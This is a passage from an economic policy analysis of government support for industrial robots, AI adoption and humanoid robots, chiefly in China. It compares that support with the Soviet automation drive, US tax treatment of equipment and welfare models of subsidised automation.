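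India shares many of China's ambitions, including self-reliance and a larger share of world manufacturing, but its wages are much lower and it has a far greater need to create jobs. Its main industrial program, which began in 2020, pays manufacturers based on their sales growth and largely leaves them to choose between workers and machines. In 2017, India's robot use was 66% below the level its wages predicted. Strategic ambition alone evidently doesn't lead a state to pay for robots. China began paying for them when its wages had already risen well above India's and its cities had money to spend.

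### The Soviet robot drive

The Soviet Union acted on these motives without market wages or firms that could refuse. *Industrial Robots in the USSR* (Jurevich 1979), an account by a Soviet robotics scientist, describes a program run under the state's five-year plan. The program's stated purposes were to free people from dangerous and boring work and to use labor more efficiently.

Other motives became more visible in the 1980s, when the economy slowed and the technological gap with the West widened. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Gorbachev's Economy* (1988) summarizes a study for the US Congress, with contributions from CIA analysts, which found that growth in the labor supply had fallen sharply. The analysts also thought the Soviet military accepted Mikhail Gorbachev's modernization of civilian industry because it expected to benefit in the long run. Popper's RAND study *The Prospects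 for Modernizing Soviet Industry* (1990) suggests a more specific military interest, which was that civilian plants would provide extra capacity in an emergency if the same flexible lines could make consumer goods and weapons.

According to Popper, Soviet factories had produced 71,000 robots by the late 1980s and were adding 15,000 a year, while about 20,000 were in use in the United States and 64,000 in Japan. IntelliNews' *Russia's robot industry struggles* gives estimates of up to 100,000 by the early 1990s. Many of the Soviet robots were simple manipulators that would not have counted as robots elsewhere. Soviet studies found a "considerable number" standing idle, though Popper gives no total, and robots were out of use more of the time than ordinary equipment.

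The robots that did work saved very little. Soviet inspectors found in 1985 that 600 robots costing about 10 million rubles saved 18,000 rubles a year, so they would have taken more than 500 years to pay for themselves. In 1987, the average payback period was 38 years in the car ministry's plants and 196 years in the heavy machinery ministry's. These figures come from L. Koshkin, who ran an organization developing a competing technology and so had reason to choose bad examples. But inspectors also found similar problems in 16 flexible manufacturing systems, in which a computer runs a group of machine tools. Five of them cost 26.9 million rubles, made a loss and freed only 24 workers, at more than a million rubles per worker.

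Soviet newspaper reports, translated in the US government publication *USSR Report* (JPRS, 1986), help explain why a state pays for automation that firms would not choose. A group of oil-equipment plants planned to install 150 robotized units and 1,000 computer-controlled machine tools in five years. At its plant in Baku, only four of nine computer-controlled tools were working, and three had stood idle for more than three months for lack of spare parts. Meanwhile, planners had told the ministry that made the electronic controls to increase its output 1.7-fold in 1985. The ministry brought in inexperienced factories, and inspectors accepted only six control systems from one batch of 28.

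No one involved had much reason to stop investing in automation. Planners set wages and prices, so managers could not use them to judge where labor was scarce or what a machine really cost. Because managers had to meet output targets, they avoided stopping a line to install new equipment, and they kept old machines as backups. Popper thinks many enterprises could not even tell whether their new machines were worth the money.

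Chinese factories face very different conditions, because firms pay most of the price of a robot themselves and lose money if it stands idle. Figures from Dongguan imply that firms there recovered their spending on machines in about 3.4 years, compared with 38 years in the Soviet car ministry. The Soviet example is therefore a poor guide to the average Chinese robot, but a better one to purchases that state-owned companies are told to make, or to machines that a firm buys mainly to collect a subsidy.

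### If robots cost more than workers

Robots could become more expensive than workers if wages fell, unemployment rose or a trade dispute made parts costly. If a worker costs $15,000 a year, a firm that borrows at 8% can pay at most about $362,000 for a system that replaces 3.6 workers for ten years. If the system cost $500,000, the firm would lose about $138,000, and the state would have to pay about 28% of the price for the firm to break even.

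The wish to keep factories at home would no longer justify subsidizing robots if they made the factories more expensive to run. A shrinking workforce would also be a weaker reason, because a real labor shortage would raise wages until robots saved money again. It would justify only training technicians in advance. City leaders might continue the subsidies for as long as their superiors rewarded them, but they would have trouble finding buyers elsewhere.

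Independence from foreign suppliers would matter less for tasks that people could take back in an embargo, but as much as before for tasks that need a robot's precision, such as handling silicon wafers in chip plants. The learning argument would hold only if the cost of automation were likely to fall below wages eventually.

Military planners would have the least reason to give up on automation because wages are low. A war takes workers out of factories, so a robot that is too expensive in peacetime may be valuable in wartime. Prestige doesn't depend on wages either, and a government that wants to be first in a technology may pay more when private buyers lose interest.

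Companies sold an estimated 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them Chinese, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues, who say that many of the advertised uses still need a person to steer the robot remotely. A robot that needs its own operator saves little or no labor. Yet Beijing has a program to support purchases of humanoids, and in its 2026 plan the central government promises to accelerate their "upgrading and commercialization". Current wages can't explain that spending. The state is betting that the machines will improve, and it wants Chinese companies to make them.

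## Whether the extra automation is wasteful

State support leads Chinese firms to buy more robots than wages justify, but the extra robots are wasteful only if the wage-justified level was already high enough for the country as a whole. Firms that cannot borrow buy fewer robots than is best for society. Firms buy too many if they ignore what happens to the workers they replace, or if they pay less tax on machines than on wages.

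### Firms that cannot borrow

To weigh the gains from a robot subsidy against its costs, Ma extended the model of Chinese industry described earlier to include households that differ in wealth and business talent. Each household chooses whether to earn a wage or run a firm, and firms with less wealthy owners pay more to use capital. Using company accounts for 2010, Ma estimated that credit problems raised the cost of capital by about 50% for a manufacturer with average assets.

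Without a subsidy, firms in the model automate only 36% as much as they would if everyone could borrow freely, which is the social optimum. The wage-justified level is therefore far too low, and the share of tasks that firms automate could nearly triple before it became too high. The table shows what happens when the government pays part of the cost of every robot:

| Effect of a subsidy of | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
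|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for robots | +13% | +28% | +65% | +113% |
| Average automation, as a share of the optimum | 40% | 44% | 58% | 80% |
| Spread of automation levels across firms | +10% | +21% | +49% | +86% |
| Output | +0.32% | +0.63% | +1.23% | +1.70% |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) | −0.52% | −1.11% | −2.40% | −4.11% |
| Wages | −0.25% | −0.56% | −1.44% | −2.77% |
| Welfare, counting everyone equally | +0.23% | +0.23% | −0.58% | −3.22% |

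TFP is output per unit of labor and capital combined. Ma measures it by comparing actual output with what the same labor and capital could produce if they were divided efficiently among firms. With a 20% subsidy, the country has more robots and could produce about 3.7% more, but it produces only 1.2% more because too many of the robots go to firms that already had plenty.

The earlier example of Ma's formula shows why. The firm with good credit uses up to 3 units of robot capacity to replace a worker, while the firm with poor credit uses up to 1.5. If 3 units moved from the first firm to the second, the first would need one more worker and the second would need two fewer. A 20% subsidy raises the cutoffs to 3.75 and 1.67. If 3.75 units then moved, the first firm would need one more worker and the second would need 2.25 fewer. Both firms automate more with the subsidy, but robot capacity is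 divided between them less efficiently.

In the model, a 20% subsidy leads the largest tenth of firms to spend 23% more on capital and hire 2.9% more workers, and their profits rise 6.8%. Sales at the smaller half of firms fall 1.7%, and 1.3% of all firms disappear. The subsidy also lowers wages and raises the return on wealth, so people without money take longer to save enough to run a firm. If the distribution of wealth stayed the same, output would rise 1.6%.

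Ma concludes that subsidies reduce welfare above 20%, but welfare is already 0.58% lower at 20%, so the harm must start at a lower rate. Interpolating between the published results puts the turning point somewhere between 13% and 16%. The average rate in Chinese policy documents, 17.5%, would then slightly reduce welfare, while the 4% that Dongguan seems to have actually paid would slightly increase it.

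### What Ma's result depends on

Whether the extra automation is wasteful depends most on the size of the credit problem. Ma infers that size from the fact that firms with fewer assets have less machinery per yuan of payroll than others in the same industry. Some of that difference may reflect what they make or how they make it, in which case fewer firms are short of robots and the subsidy does less good. The productivity loss also depends on Ma's choice to add borrowing costs to the subsidized price. If the model multiplied the two instead, as Su suggested it might, the subsidy would not widen the proportional gap between the firms' cutoffs.

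The subsidy probably looks better than it is because the analysis assumes that workers who lose their jobs immediately find new ones at a slightly lower wage. It also assumes that the government funds the subsidy with an equal tax on every household, which discourages nobody from working. That tax burdens the poor most. Judged by its effect on the worst-off, even a 5% subsidy reduces welfare by 3.75%, and a 20% subsidy reduces it by 23%.

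The model also leaves out the possibility that robot makers learn from their extra sales, which would strengthen the case for the subsidy, and the rules that limit the subsidy to local robots, which would weaken it.

*Policy and Misallocation* (Chen, Herrera and Lugauer, 2022) found evidence of a similar problem in Chinese company data. When the government targeted an industry for support, productivity gaps between its firms widened compared with other industries. Wider gaps are a sign of misallocation, meaning that other firms could use the same capital and labor more productively. The study covers industrial policy in general, so it supports Ma's mechanism but doesn't confirm the size of the effect for robots.

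If poor access to credit is the problem, the government could address it directly. In the example, halving the extra borrowing cost of the firm with poor credit would raise its cutoff from 1.5 to 2, while a 20% subsidy would raise it to 1.67. Halving that cost would also give nothing to the firm that can already borrow.

### Workers who need time to find new jobs

In the earlier example, a firm that pays workers $15,000 and borrows at 8% gains about $112,000 from a robot system that replaces 3.6 of them. Society gains as much if those workers immediately find equally productive jobs. If they produce nothing while they search, society loses $54,000 a year, which cancels the whole gain after about 2.4 years. If a robot barely pays for itself, even brief unemployment cancels the gain. Most of the robots that a subsidy adds barely pay for themselves, except at firms that wanted more robots but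 could not borrow.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, identify another inefficiency, which depends on when people gain and lose income. Displaced workers lose pay at first and recover part of it later, as they find or train for other work. They would like to borrow against that future pay but can't. Suppose such a worker would be willing to pay up to 25% interest on a loan. For that worker, $100 next year is worth $80 today, while a firm that borrows at 5% values it at about $95. The firm therefore accepts some projects whose later gains wouldn't justify the early losses to the workers who bear them.

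In their model, calibrated to the United States, the government should slow automation but not stop it. Half of the eventual automation takes place within 16 years without intervention, and within 22 years under the best policy, which is a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Overall welfare rises by 0.20%, even if the government gives no special weight to equality.

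That gain is modest and sensitive to the model's details. It was 4%, 20 times as large, in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft of *Inefficient Automation*. The case for delay does not depend on this one model, though. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also calculate temporary taxes on technology that replaces routine jobs. If these economists are right, a subsidy that leads firms to buy robots two years early, as Chinese subsidies mostly did when wages were rising fast, speeds up automation that policy should slow down.

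### Pay and jobs in China

Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022) measured how robots affected Chinese workers in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, using a survey that followed the same people from 2010 to 2016. They calculated each city's exposure to robots from the share of its workers in each industry in 2000. For example, if a tenth of a city's workers made electronics, and that industry later had 5 robots per 1,000 workers nationwide, electronics added 0.5 to the city's score. Because a boom in a Chinese industry could affect both robot adoption and jobs, they used robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries to isolate the effect of better technology.

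People in cities with one standard deviation more exposure were 6 percentage points less likely to have a job, a fall of 7.5%. Their hourly pay was 9% lower, but those still employed worked 14% more hours, so annual income did not change significantly. The losses fell mainly on less educated workers, and were larger among men and among prime-age and older workers. Older workers retired earlier, and younger ones took more technical training.

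Exposed families also borrowed 10% more and kept their spending steady. This weakens Beraja and Zorzi's argument as applied to China, since the argument depends on displaced workers being unable to borrow. But the result is an average over all families in a city, and the families of workers who lost their jobs may have fared worse.

The estimates compare cities with one another, so they miss any effect that reached the whole country, such as cheaper goods or new jobs elsewhere. They also changed between versions. *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019) estimated that employment fell by 3% and hourly pay by 7%. The losses in its city data were concentrated in state-owned firms, and places with more robots had more strikes and protests. A later summary (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2023) stresses that the effects are short-run and cites research on Indonesia in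 which robots raised both productivity and employment.

Dongguan's deputy mayor said most firms in the city's program kept or increased their staff. That could be true even if Giuntella and colleagues' less favorable findings are right, because the program's figures leave out workers at competitors that lost business. A survey that follows people counts them wherever they worked, so it is better evidence of how workers fared.

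The study's method captures robots that firms bought because the technology had improved, not because a city paid for them. If subsidized robots displace as many workers but save their owners less, they do the same harm for a smaller benefit. Subsidized robots are a minority of all robots, so most of the job losses would have occurred without purchase subsidies.

### Taxes that favor machines

A government can also encourage too much automation without subsidizing robots, by taxing labor more heavily than equipment. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labor at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

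Suppose a worker costs a firm $30 an hour, of which taxes take 25.5%, and a machine does the same work for $29. The firm saves $1 an hour by automating. Suppose also that the worker's take-home pay of about $22 was the least they would accept. If they find no other job, the country spends $29 on a machine to free up time the worker valued at about $22, a loss of about $7 an hour.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Moving to them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4%, but raise welfare by only 0.38%. If the government left both rates alone, it could tax automation at about 10%, so that firms automated a task only when doing so cut its cost by more than 10%. The Boston Consulting Group found that companies already wait for a saving of at least 15%. If that margin is simple caution,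 firms already automate less than the model assumes, but if it covers the real costs of reorganizing a factory, the argument still holds.

American taxes on machines have fallen further since then. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) examines a tax law of that year that lets firms permanently deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, instead of over several years. It measures the share of a new investment's return that goes to taxes:

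| Investment by a corporation | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Equipment bought entirely with debt | −10.7% | −21.2% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% |

The negative rates mean the tax system subsidizes the purchase. Acemoglu and colleagues define their rates differently, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series. The law reduced the cost of using capital by 2.3% on average, and the Congressional Research Service expects this to raise investment by only 1.4%. A Chinese city that pays 17.5% of a robot's price offers a far stronger incentive, but only to some firms and for robots alone.

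Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, and the Cato Institute (2026) both deny that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor. Michel points out that firms already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so deducting a machine immediately only gives it the same treatment. That is true of the tax on business profits, but workers also pay income and payroll taxes on their wages, while the 3.3% rate on equipment already includes the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay on their returns. The gap is smaller for investments taxed at higher rates, such as land and inventories, but firms don't use those to replace workers.

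By the corrected estimate for 2021, American factories had only 57% of the robots predicted from the country's wages. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, the United States still had too much automation overall, counting software and other equipment.

### Learning and scale: the case of electric vehicles

The strongest economic argument for extra robots is that buying robots now makes later ones cheaper. Electric vehicles are a good test of this argument because China subsidized their buyers heavily and the electric share of car sales then rose from 1% in 2015 to 45% in 2024 (Hao and Li, 2026, *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China*). Hao and Li used sales data from 79 cities to model how buyers choose between cars and how carmakers set prices. They then estimated what would have happened without the subsidies still in place in 2024, mainly an exemption from the purchase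 tax.

Each yuan of subsidy in 2024 produced about 3.38 yuan in gains to buyers and producers. Removing the subsidies would have cut electric vehicles' share by 23% to 33%. About half of the welfare loss would have come from higher production costs, because carmakers would have built fewer vehicles and learned less from building them. By one estimate, battery costs fall about 23% each time cumulative output doubles.

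Hao and Li attribute the largest part of the growth since 2015 to improvements in the cars' quality, such as longer range, and smaller parts to a wider choice of models and cheaper batteries. The government reduced subsidies over the period, which slowed growth. Hao and Li do not compare the subsidies with other policies, such as research grants or fuel-economy rules, so even if the subsidies paid off, they may not have been the best use of the money.

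Robots probably offer less room for such learning. Since the work of local specialists makes up about two-thirds of a robot system's cost, a 23% fall in the price of the arm would make the whole system less than 8% cheaper. Chinese firms also install only a few hundred thousand robots a year, and each system must fit a particular factory. If cheaper arms led more firms to automate, specialists would gain experience too, but that knowledge spreads less easily than a cheaper part.

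A related argument is that an industry becomes more productive as it grows, a benefit no single firm takes into account. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy*, calculated the best subsidies and tariffs for seven regions and 44 sectors. The best subsidies were larger in sectors with stronger economies of scale, both when each region pursued its own interest and when all regions cooperated, so such subsidies need not come at other countries' expense. This result would justify extra support for robot making only if its economies of scale were unusually large. It would also justify supporting production anywhere in China, whereas many city programs pay only for locally made robots.

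### The bill for industrial policy

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses company accounts and land records to estimate that cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favored sectors together cost about 4% of GDP a year. *China's Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*, an article by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, an advocacy group, quotes the paper's 2023 breakdown of 2.0% of GDP for cash subsidies, 1.5% for tax benefits, 0.5% for land and 0.4% for credit.

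They estimate that the resulting misallocation lowers China's TFP by about 1.2%. In their NewsDay column, *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, they acknowledge that the support helped develop particular industries and technologies. They count duplication among its costs, because local governments compete to subsidize the same national priorities.

Even at the upper limit of about $2.1 billion, robot purchase subsidies would have been less than 0.3% of all support in 2024. Ma's estimated loss of 2.4% is twice the IMF economists' 1.2% for all policies combined, but it covers only industry, which is about 30% of the Chinese economy, and assumes that the government pays 20% of the price of every robot. Actual programs subsidize far fewer purchases, so they probably reduce China's productivity by only a small fraction of Ma's estimate.

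Support for robot makers may waste more. Garcia-Macia and colleagues found that subsidies lead firms to produce more than they would in an undistorted market, while trade and regulatory barriers have the opposite effect. Robot making shows some signs of this overcapacity. Thousands of companies had entered the business by 2015, and Chinese factories made 773,000 robots in 2025, about four times the number of Chinese-made robots that Chinese firms installed. Exports and simpler machines account for an unknown part of the difference, so hundreds of thousands of robots did not necessarily go unsold.

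In a price war, prices should fall faster than costs. The average price of a robot sold in China fell about 6.5% a year between 2016 and 2023. Ma assumes that prices fell about 8% a year before any city paid a subsidy, so they do not seem to have dropped unusually fast once the subsidies began. At four listed robot makers in 2016, subsidies made up 40% of net profits, so those firms would still have made money without them. Neither figure covers the period since 2023, when output grew further and the central government promised to tackle "vicious competition" across the economy. A price war would benefit factories that buy robots, in China and abroad. The robot makers' owners and banks would lose money, as would the cities that had paid for plants the market did not need.

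## Government programs to spread AI and humanoid robots

In the 2010s, China's central government set targets for robot density and left most of the spending to cities. It has since extended this approach to AI software. In 2026, it took a more direct role with humanoid robots by setting a minimum number of workplaces for provinces and state-owned companies to open to them. Whether a humanoid can repay its cost in a Chinese factory depends heavily on how often it fails, and few have worked long enough for their failure rates to be known.

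### AI Plus and its missing definition

The State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025 with its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), addressed to every province and ministry. The initiative covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants the penetration rate of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also promises a "smart society" for 2035 but sets no numerical target for it.

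The targets have no published method of measurement. The State Council did not define which devices and agents count, or whether the rate is a share of people, firms or machines. Depending on the definition, the 2027 target could be met almost automatically or be very hard to reach. Suppose the definition covers smartphones with built-in AI, and people replace their phones every four years. If every phone sold since the start of 2025 qualified, three-quarters of phones would count by the end of 2027, even if their owners never used the AI.

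A count of firms would give a much lower figure. An official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) said in July 2026 that AI applications had passed 30% penetration among larger industrial companies, according to Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). That figure covers all AI applications, not just agents. Robot density had the same weakness as a measure, since China met its 2020 goals only on a count that left out most factory workers.

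### Agents, vouchers and state-owned pioneers

In January 2026, MIIT and seven other agencies posted the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which sets separate targets for the industrial part of AI Plus. By 2027, the agencies want three to five general-purpose AI models used deeply in manufacturing, 1,000 industrial agents, 100 industrial datasets and 500 "application scenarios". A scenario is a particular job in a particular setting, such as controlling the heat of a cement kiln. The agencies also plan to select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for others to copy.

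Officials can meet all of these targets by choosing and certifying projects, much as Dongguan's officials counted machines and jobs replaced. None of the targets measures output, cost or hours saved. When the agencies published them, they had not yet set up their "application monitoring and evaluation metrics".

Local governments again provide the subsidies. The agencies encourage them to hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower firms' costs for computing power and AI models. These are the software equivalent of subsidies for buying robots. In February 2026, Shanghai's Minhang district announced that it would cover up to 30% of what embodied AI companies spend on computing for major research, capped at 5 million yuan a year. Its cap for developing robot parts is 30 million yuan per project, so here too makers can get the larger sums.

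Vouchers for renting AI models probably waste less than robot subsidies do. A firm can stop renting a model when its voucher runs out, whereas a factory that buys a robot with public help has already spent most of the money and may keep using the machine even if buying it was a mistake. A city that tracked which firms kept renting at full price would learn cheaply which uses are worth the money. However, a voucher does not pay for retraining staff or reorganizing work, so it may mostly produce trials that end when the voucher does.

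The agencies call their approach "market-led", which is more accurate for private firms than for central SOEs, the companies that answer directly to the national government. Private firms can ignore the program, and the agencies plan to rely on existing funding channels and a national AI investment fund. But the agencies want central SOEs to "pioneer and experiment" and to provide large-scale sites for AI. Those companies would find it hard to refuse, because one of the eight agencies, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), oversees them as their owner. State-owned firms did not lead in robot use in the 2015 factory survey, so if they now adopt AI well ahead of similar private firms, pressure is a more likely reason than profit.

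### The humanoid campaign of 2026

In 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology predicted that humanoid robots would follow computers, smartphones and electric vehicles as the next disruptive product. It wanted mass production by 2025, and Chinese companies met that goal. They shipped about 17,000 robots that year, and by the end of it more than 140 companies had introduced over 330 models, according to Economic Information Daily's *两部门启动实景实训行动* (2026), but few of the robots shipped did regular work.

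On June 9, 2026, MIIT and SASAC announced a campaign to change that. The full notice, in MIIT's *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026), is addressed to central SOEs and ten provinces and cities: Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Each province or city had to select at least 20 workplaces, and each participating SOE at least ten. Plans were due by June 30 and results by November 30.

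Each workplace goes through the same steps:

1. The owner opens a real workstation with a clearly defined task and changes it as little as possible.
2. The owner forms a consortium with a robot maker, suppliers and researchers, and they agree on performance goals and on who owns the results.
3. The robots train on the job, and the consortium collects data to improve them.
4. The owner, or an outside body it hires, tests the success rate, efficiency gain, safety and economic viability.
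5. If the robots pass, the province or SOE promotes them at similar sites.

The agencies asked provinces to contribute special funds and awards rather than offering a national subsidy per robot. They also suggested leasing or pay-per-use contracts, so that users would not have to buy the robots, and promised that later policies and projects would favor regions and companies that did well. The Beijing consultancy China Policy's summary, *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, describes the result as state-led scaling up because of the quotas and the requirement to copy what works.

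News reports made the campaign's main number sound firmer than it is. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reported a push to support the deployment of 10,000 units by the end of the year, but the Chinese notice calls for the *capacity* to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. Officials could claim that capacity with far fewer robots at work. The planning form from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also counts four-legged robots and humanoids on wheels. Its sample entry lists ten robots planned for one site. At that rate, 10,000 robots would need 1,000 sites, five times the combined minimum number of sites for the ten provinces and cities.

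The sample entry sets a demanding test. The robot has to plug high-voltage test connectors into battery packs, a job that exposes workers to electric arcs and that ordinary automation handles badly because the packs vary. It must finish each cycle within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. But the owner can run the test itself, and the province that reports the results stands to gain if they are good. The form prevents only the simplest way of inflating the numbers, by counting near-identical workplaces as one.

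Robots learn physical tasks partly from recordings of real work, and the internet has far less of this material than text. One company's recordings could improve other companies' robots, so each company has too little incentive to pay for them. This is the best economic argument for the campaign, but it holds only if companies share the data. The agencies ask for orderly sharing that protects trade secrets, and they let each consortium decide how to divide its intellectual property.

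The rush to build dedicated training centers has had discouraging results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, found in *具身智能训练场研究报告(2026年)* (2026) that the centers duplicated one another's tasks, produced limited usable data that did not circulate well, and had no lasting business model.

The campaign is also meant to create orders. Wei Kai, who heads the same academy's AI institute, told Economic Information Daily that it would quickly raise demand for Chinese humanoids and speed the replacement of foreign motors, gearboxes and sensors. Orders for 10,000 robots at about 200,000 yuan each would total about 2 billion yuan, roughly what the largest maker, AgiBot, earned in the first half of 2026.

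### The planning agency's warnings

The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, has been more cautious. Its spokesperson Li Chao said in November 2025 that China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, over half of them startups or newcomers from other industries, and that the technology, business models and uses were not yet mature, according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025). On August 28, 2026, two months after the campaign's first deadline, she urged companies to avoid blind imitation and herd behavior and to build on local strengths, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality*.

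Local plans show why she was worried. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* calls for at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced models and 100 large-scale uses by 2027, with total production above 10,000 robots. The Tianjin Municipal Government's *天津市智能机器人产业创新发展行动方案（2026—2028年）* sets targets of at least 100 demonstration uses and 20 training sites, the latter matching the national quota. It also calls for the Beijing region to supply more than 60% of its own robot industry's needs. Because of the national quota, a mayor who wants to follow the planning agency's advice and specialize in something else still has to find 20 workplaces for robots.

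MIIT and SASAC told provinces not to crowd into the same kinds of workplace, but neither that instruction nor Li Chao's statement limits how many companies a city may support. The campaign rewards activity even if the planning agency advises restraint.

### What a humanoid costs and saves

Makers' accounts give a rough idea of what humanoids sell for. AgiBot had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about 206,000 yuan ($31,000) each, because the company also sells other things. UBTech, which makes larger factory models, sold 1,079 full-sized humanoids in 2025. Their average price was about 760,000 yuan ($113,000), based on the revenue figures in *China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026).

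Speed is a bigger problem than price. UBTech told the Financial Times in January 2026 that its Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at some tasks, such as stacking boxes. Executives in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the machines struggle when a job departs from its programmed routine. According to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), even separating two pieces of fabric is hard, because too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it.

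The ministry's battery task shows how speed and reliability combine. A person or robot that takes 15 seconds per cycle completes 240 an hour. If the robot succeeds 99% of the time, it fails 2.4 times an hour, and a worker who needs two minutes to fix each failure spends 8% of the hour on it. At 95%, the repairs take 40% of the hour. Suppose each worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, about $15,000, and the robot runs two shifts. Its payback period in years is then:

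| Robot's performance | Robot costs 200,000 yuan | Robot costs 760,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as a person, 99% success | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| As fast as a person, 95% success | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Half as fast, 99% success | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Half as fast, 95% success | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| Half as fast, 90% success | 10 | 38 |

At success rates below 87.5%, the robot saves nothing at any price, because fixing its mistakes takes longer than doing the job. The table excludes maintenance, software and installation, so actual payback periods would be longer. A humanoid that wore out after three years would repay its cost in only three of the five cases at the lower price and in none at the higher price.

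For the cheaper robot working at half speed with a 95% success rate, a subsidy at the average Chinese rate of 17.5% shortens the payback period from 3.3 years to 2.8. Raising the success rate to 99% shortens it to 2.2. A program that makes robots more reliable is therefore worth more to users than one that pays part of the price, and the improvement outlasts the program.

Humanoids could cost less to install and program than ordinary industrial robots, because a machine shaped like a person should fit more easily into a factory built for people. So far, though, each task in the campaign needs a consortium of companies and researchers to get the robot working. Their work is also an installation and programming cost, even if the user does not pay for it.

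The best-known factory trial is too short to show whether the robots save enough labor to justify their use. AgiBot broadcast its G2 robots working an eight-hour shift at Longcheer's tablet plant in Nanchang, and planned to have 100 robots deployed by the third quarter. A machine on two shifts works about 4,000 hours a year, so the broadcast covered about 0.2% of a year's work. Longcheer also makes data-collection equipment, according to Global Times' *China's hidden robotics engine* (2026), which gives it a stake in the industry's success. It may therefore gain from hosting the robots even if they save little labor.

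### Who buys the robots

Chinese companies are making humanoid robots much faster than factories are putting them to work, and Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that mass production has outrun proven demand. Counts of the robots vary widely. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry committee's count of more than 40,000 Chinese shipments in the first half of 2026 and its estimate that these were 97% of the world total. But by Counterpoint Research's count, AgiBot's 9,700 robots were 43.1% of the world total, which implies only about 22,500 worldwide. The two counts probably differ in which machines they include as humanoids.

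Research labs, universities and showrooms have been important customers. Unitree's listing documents show that it earned nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue from research and education in the first nine months of 2025, and about a tenth from industrial uses. Many Chinese universities and laboratories are public, so the state indirectly pays for some of these purchases. Households may become another market, since UBTech says it has more than 13,300 pre-orders for a companion robot. Labs, universities, showrooms and households are not replacing factory workers, so their purchases are weak evidence of whether wages justify humanoids in industry.

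In October 2026, the MIIT official Wei Wei said companies were testing or using embodied AI in more than 300 priority scenarios, according to Zhang's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026). That is three times the campaign's goal of 100 high-value uses, but ten SOEs would reach 300 just by meeting their minimum quotas. Wei expected more than 100,000 humanoids to be produced in 2026. Even if 10,000 entered regular work, they would be about a tenth of the year's output.

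Provinces and state-owned enterprises had to submit their final reports by November 30, and no national total of working robots appears to have been published in the first days of December. The agencies promised to evaluate the reports and publicize good examples, but did not commit to publishing failures or the number of robots still in use. The best-known robot makers reported strong results in the autumn. Unitree's revenue rose 56% in the first nine months of the year, and its profit more than tripled. Robots often bring in less than 1% of sales for the many parts makers entering the business, according to Global Times.

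### The United States, South Korea and India

Other governments also promote AI and robots, though fewer of them set quantities for the whole economy.

| Government | Sets quantities | Pays users |
|---|---|---|
| China | Penetration rates, scenarios and workplaces | Mainly through local governments |
| United States, private firms | No | Through tax deductions for all equipment |
| United States, military | Deadlines for new models | The government is the user |
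| South Korea | Robots and AI use in factories | Up to half the cost of a "smart factory" |
| India | Computing capacity | Part of the cost of computing |

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 mainly removes obstacles for private users. It calls for lighter regulation and test sites where companies can try AI under relaxed rules, but sets no target for national adoption. It is more directive about the government's own staff, and asks agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit access to advanced language models. OpenAI and Anthropic then offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year, so the sellers subsidized the government, presumably to win later business.

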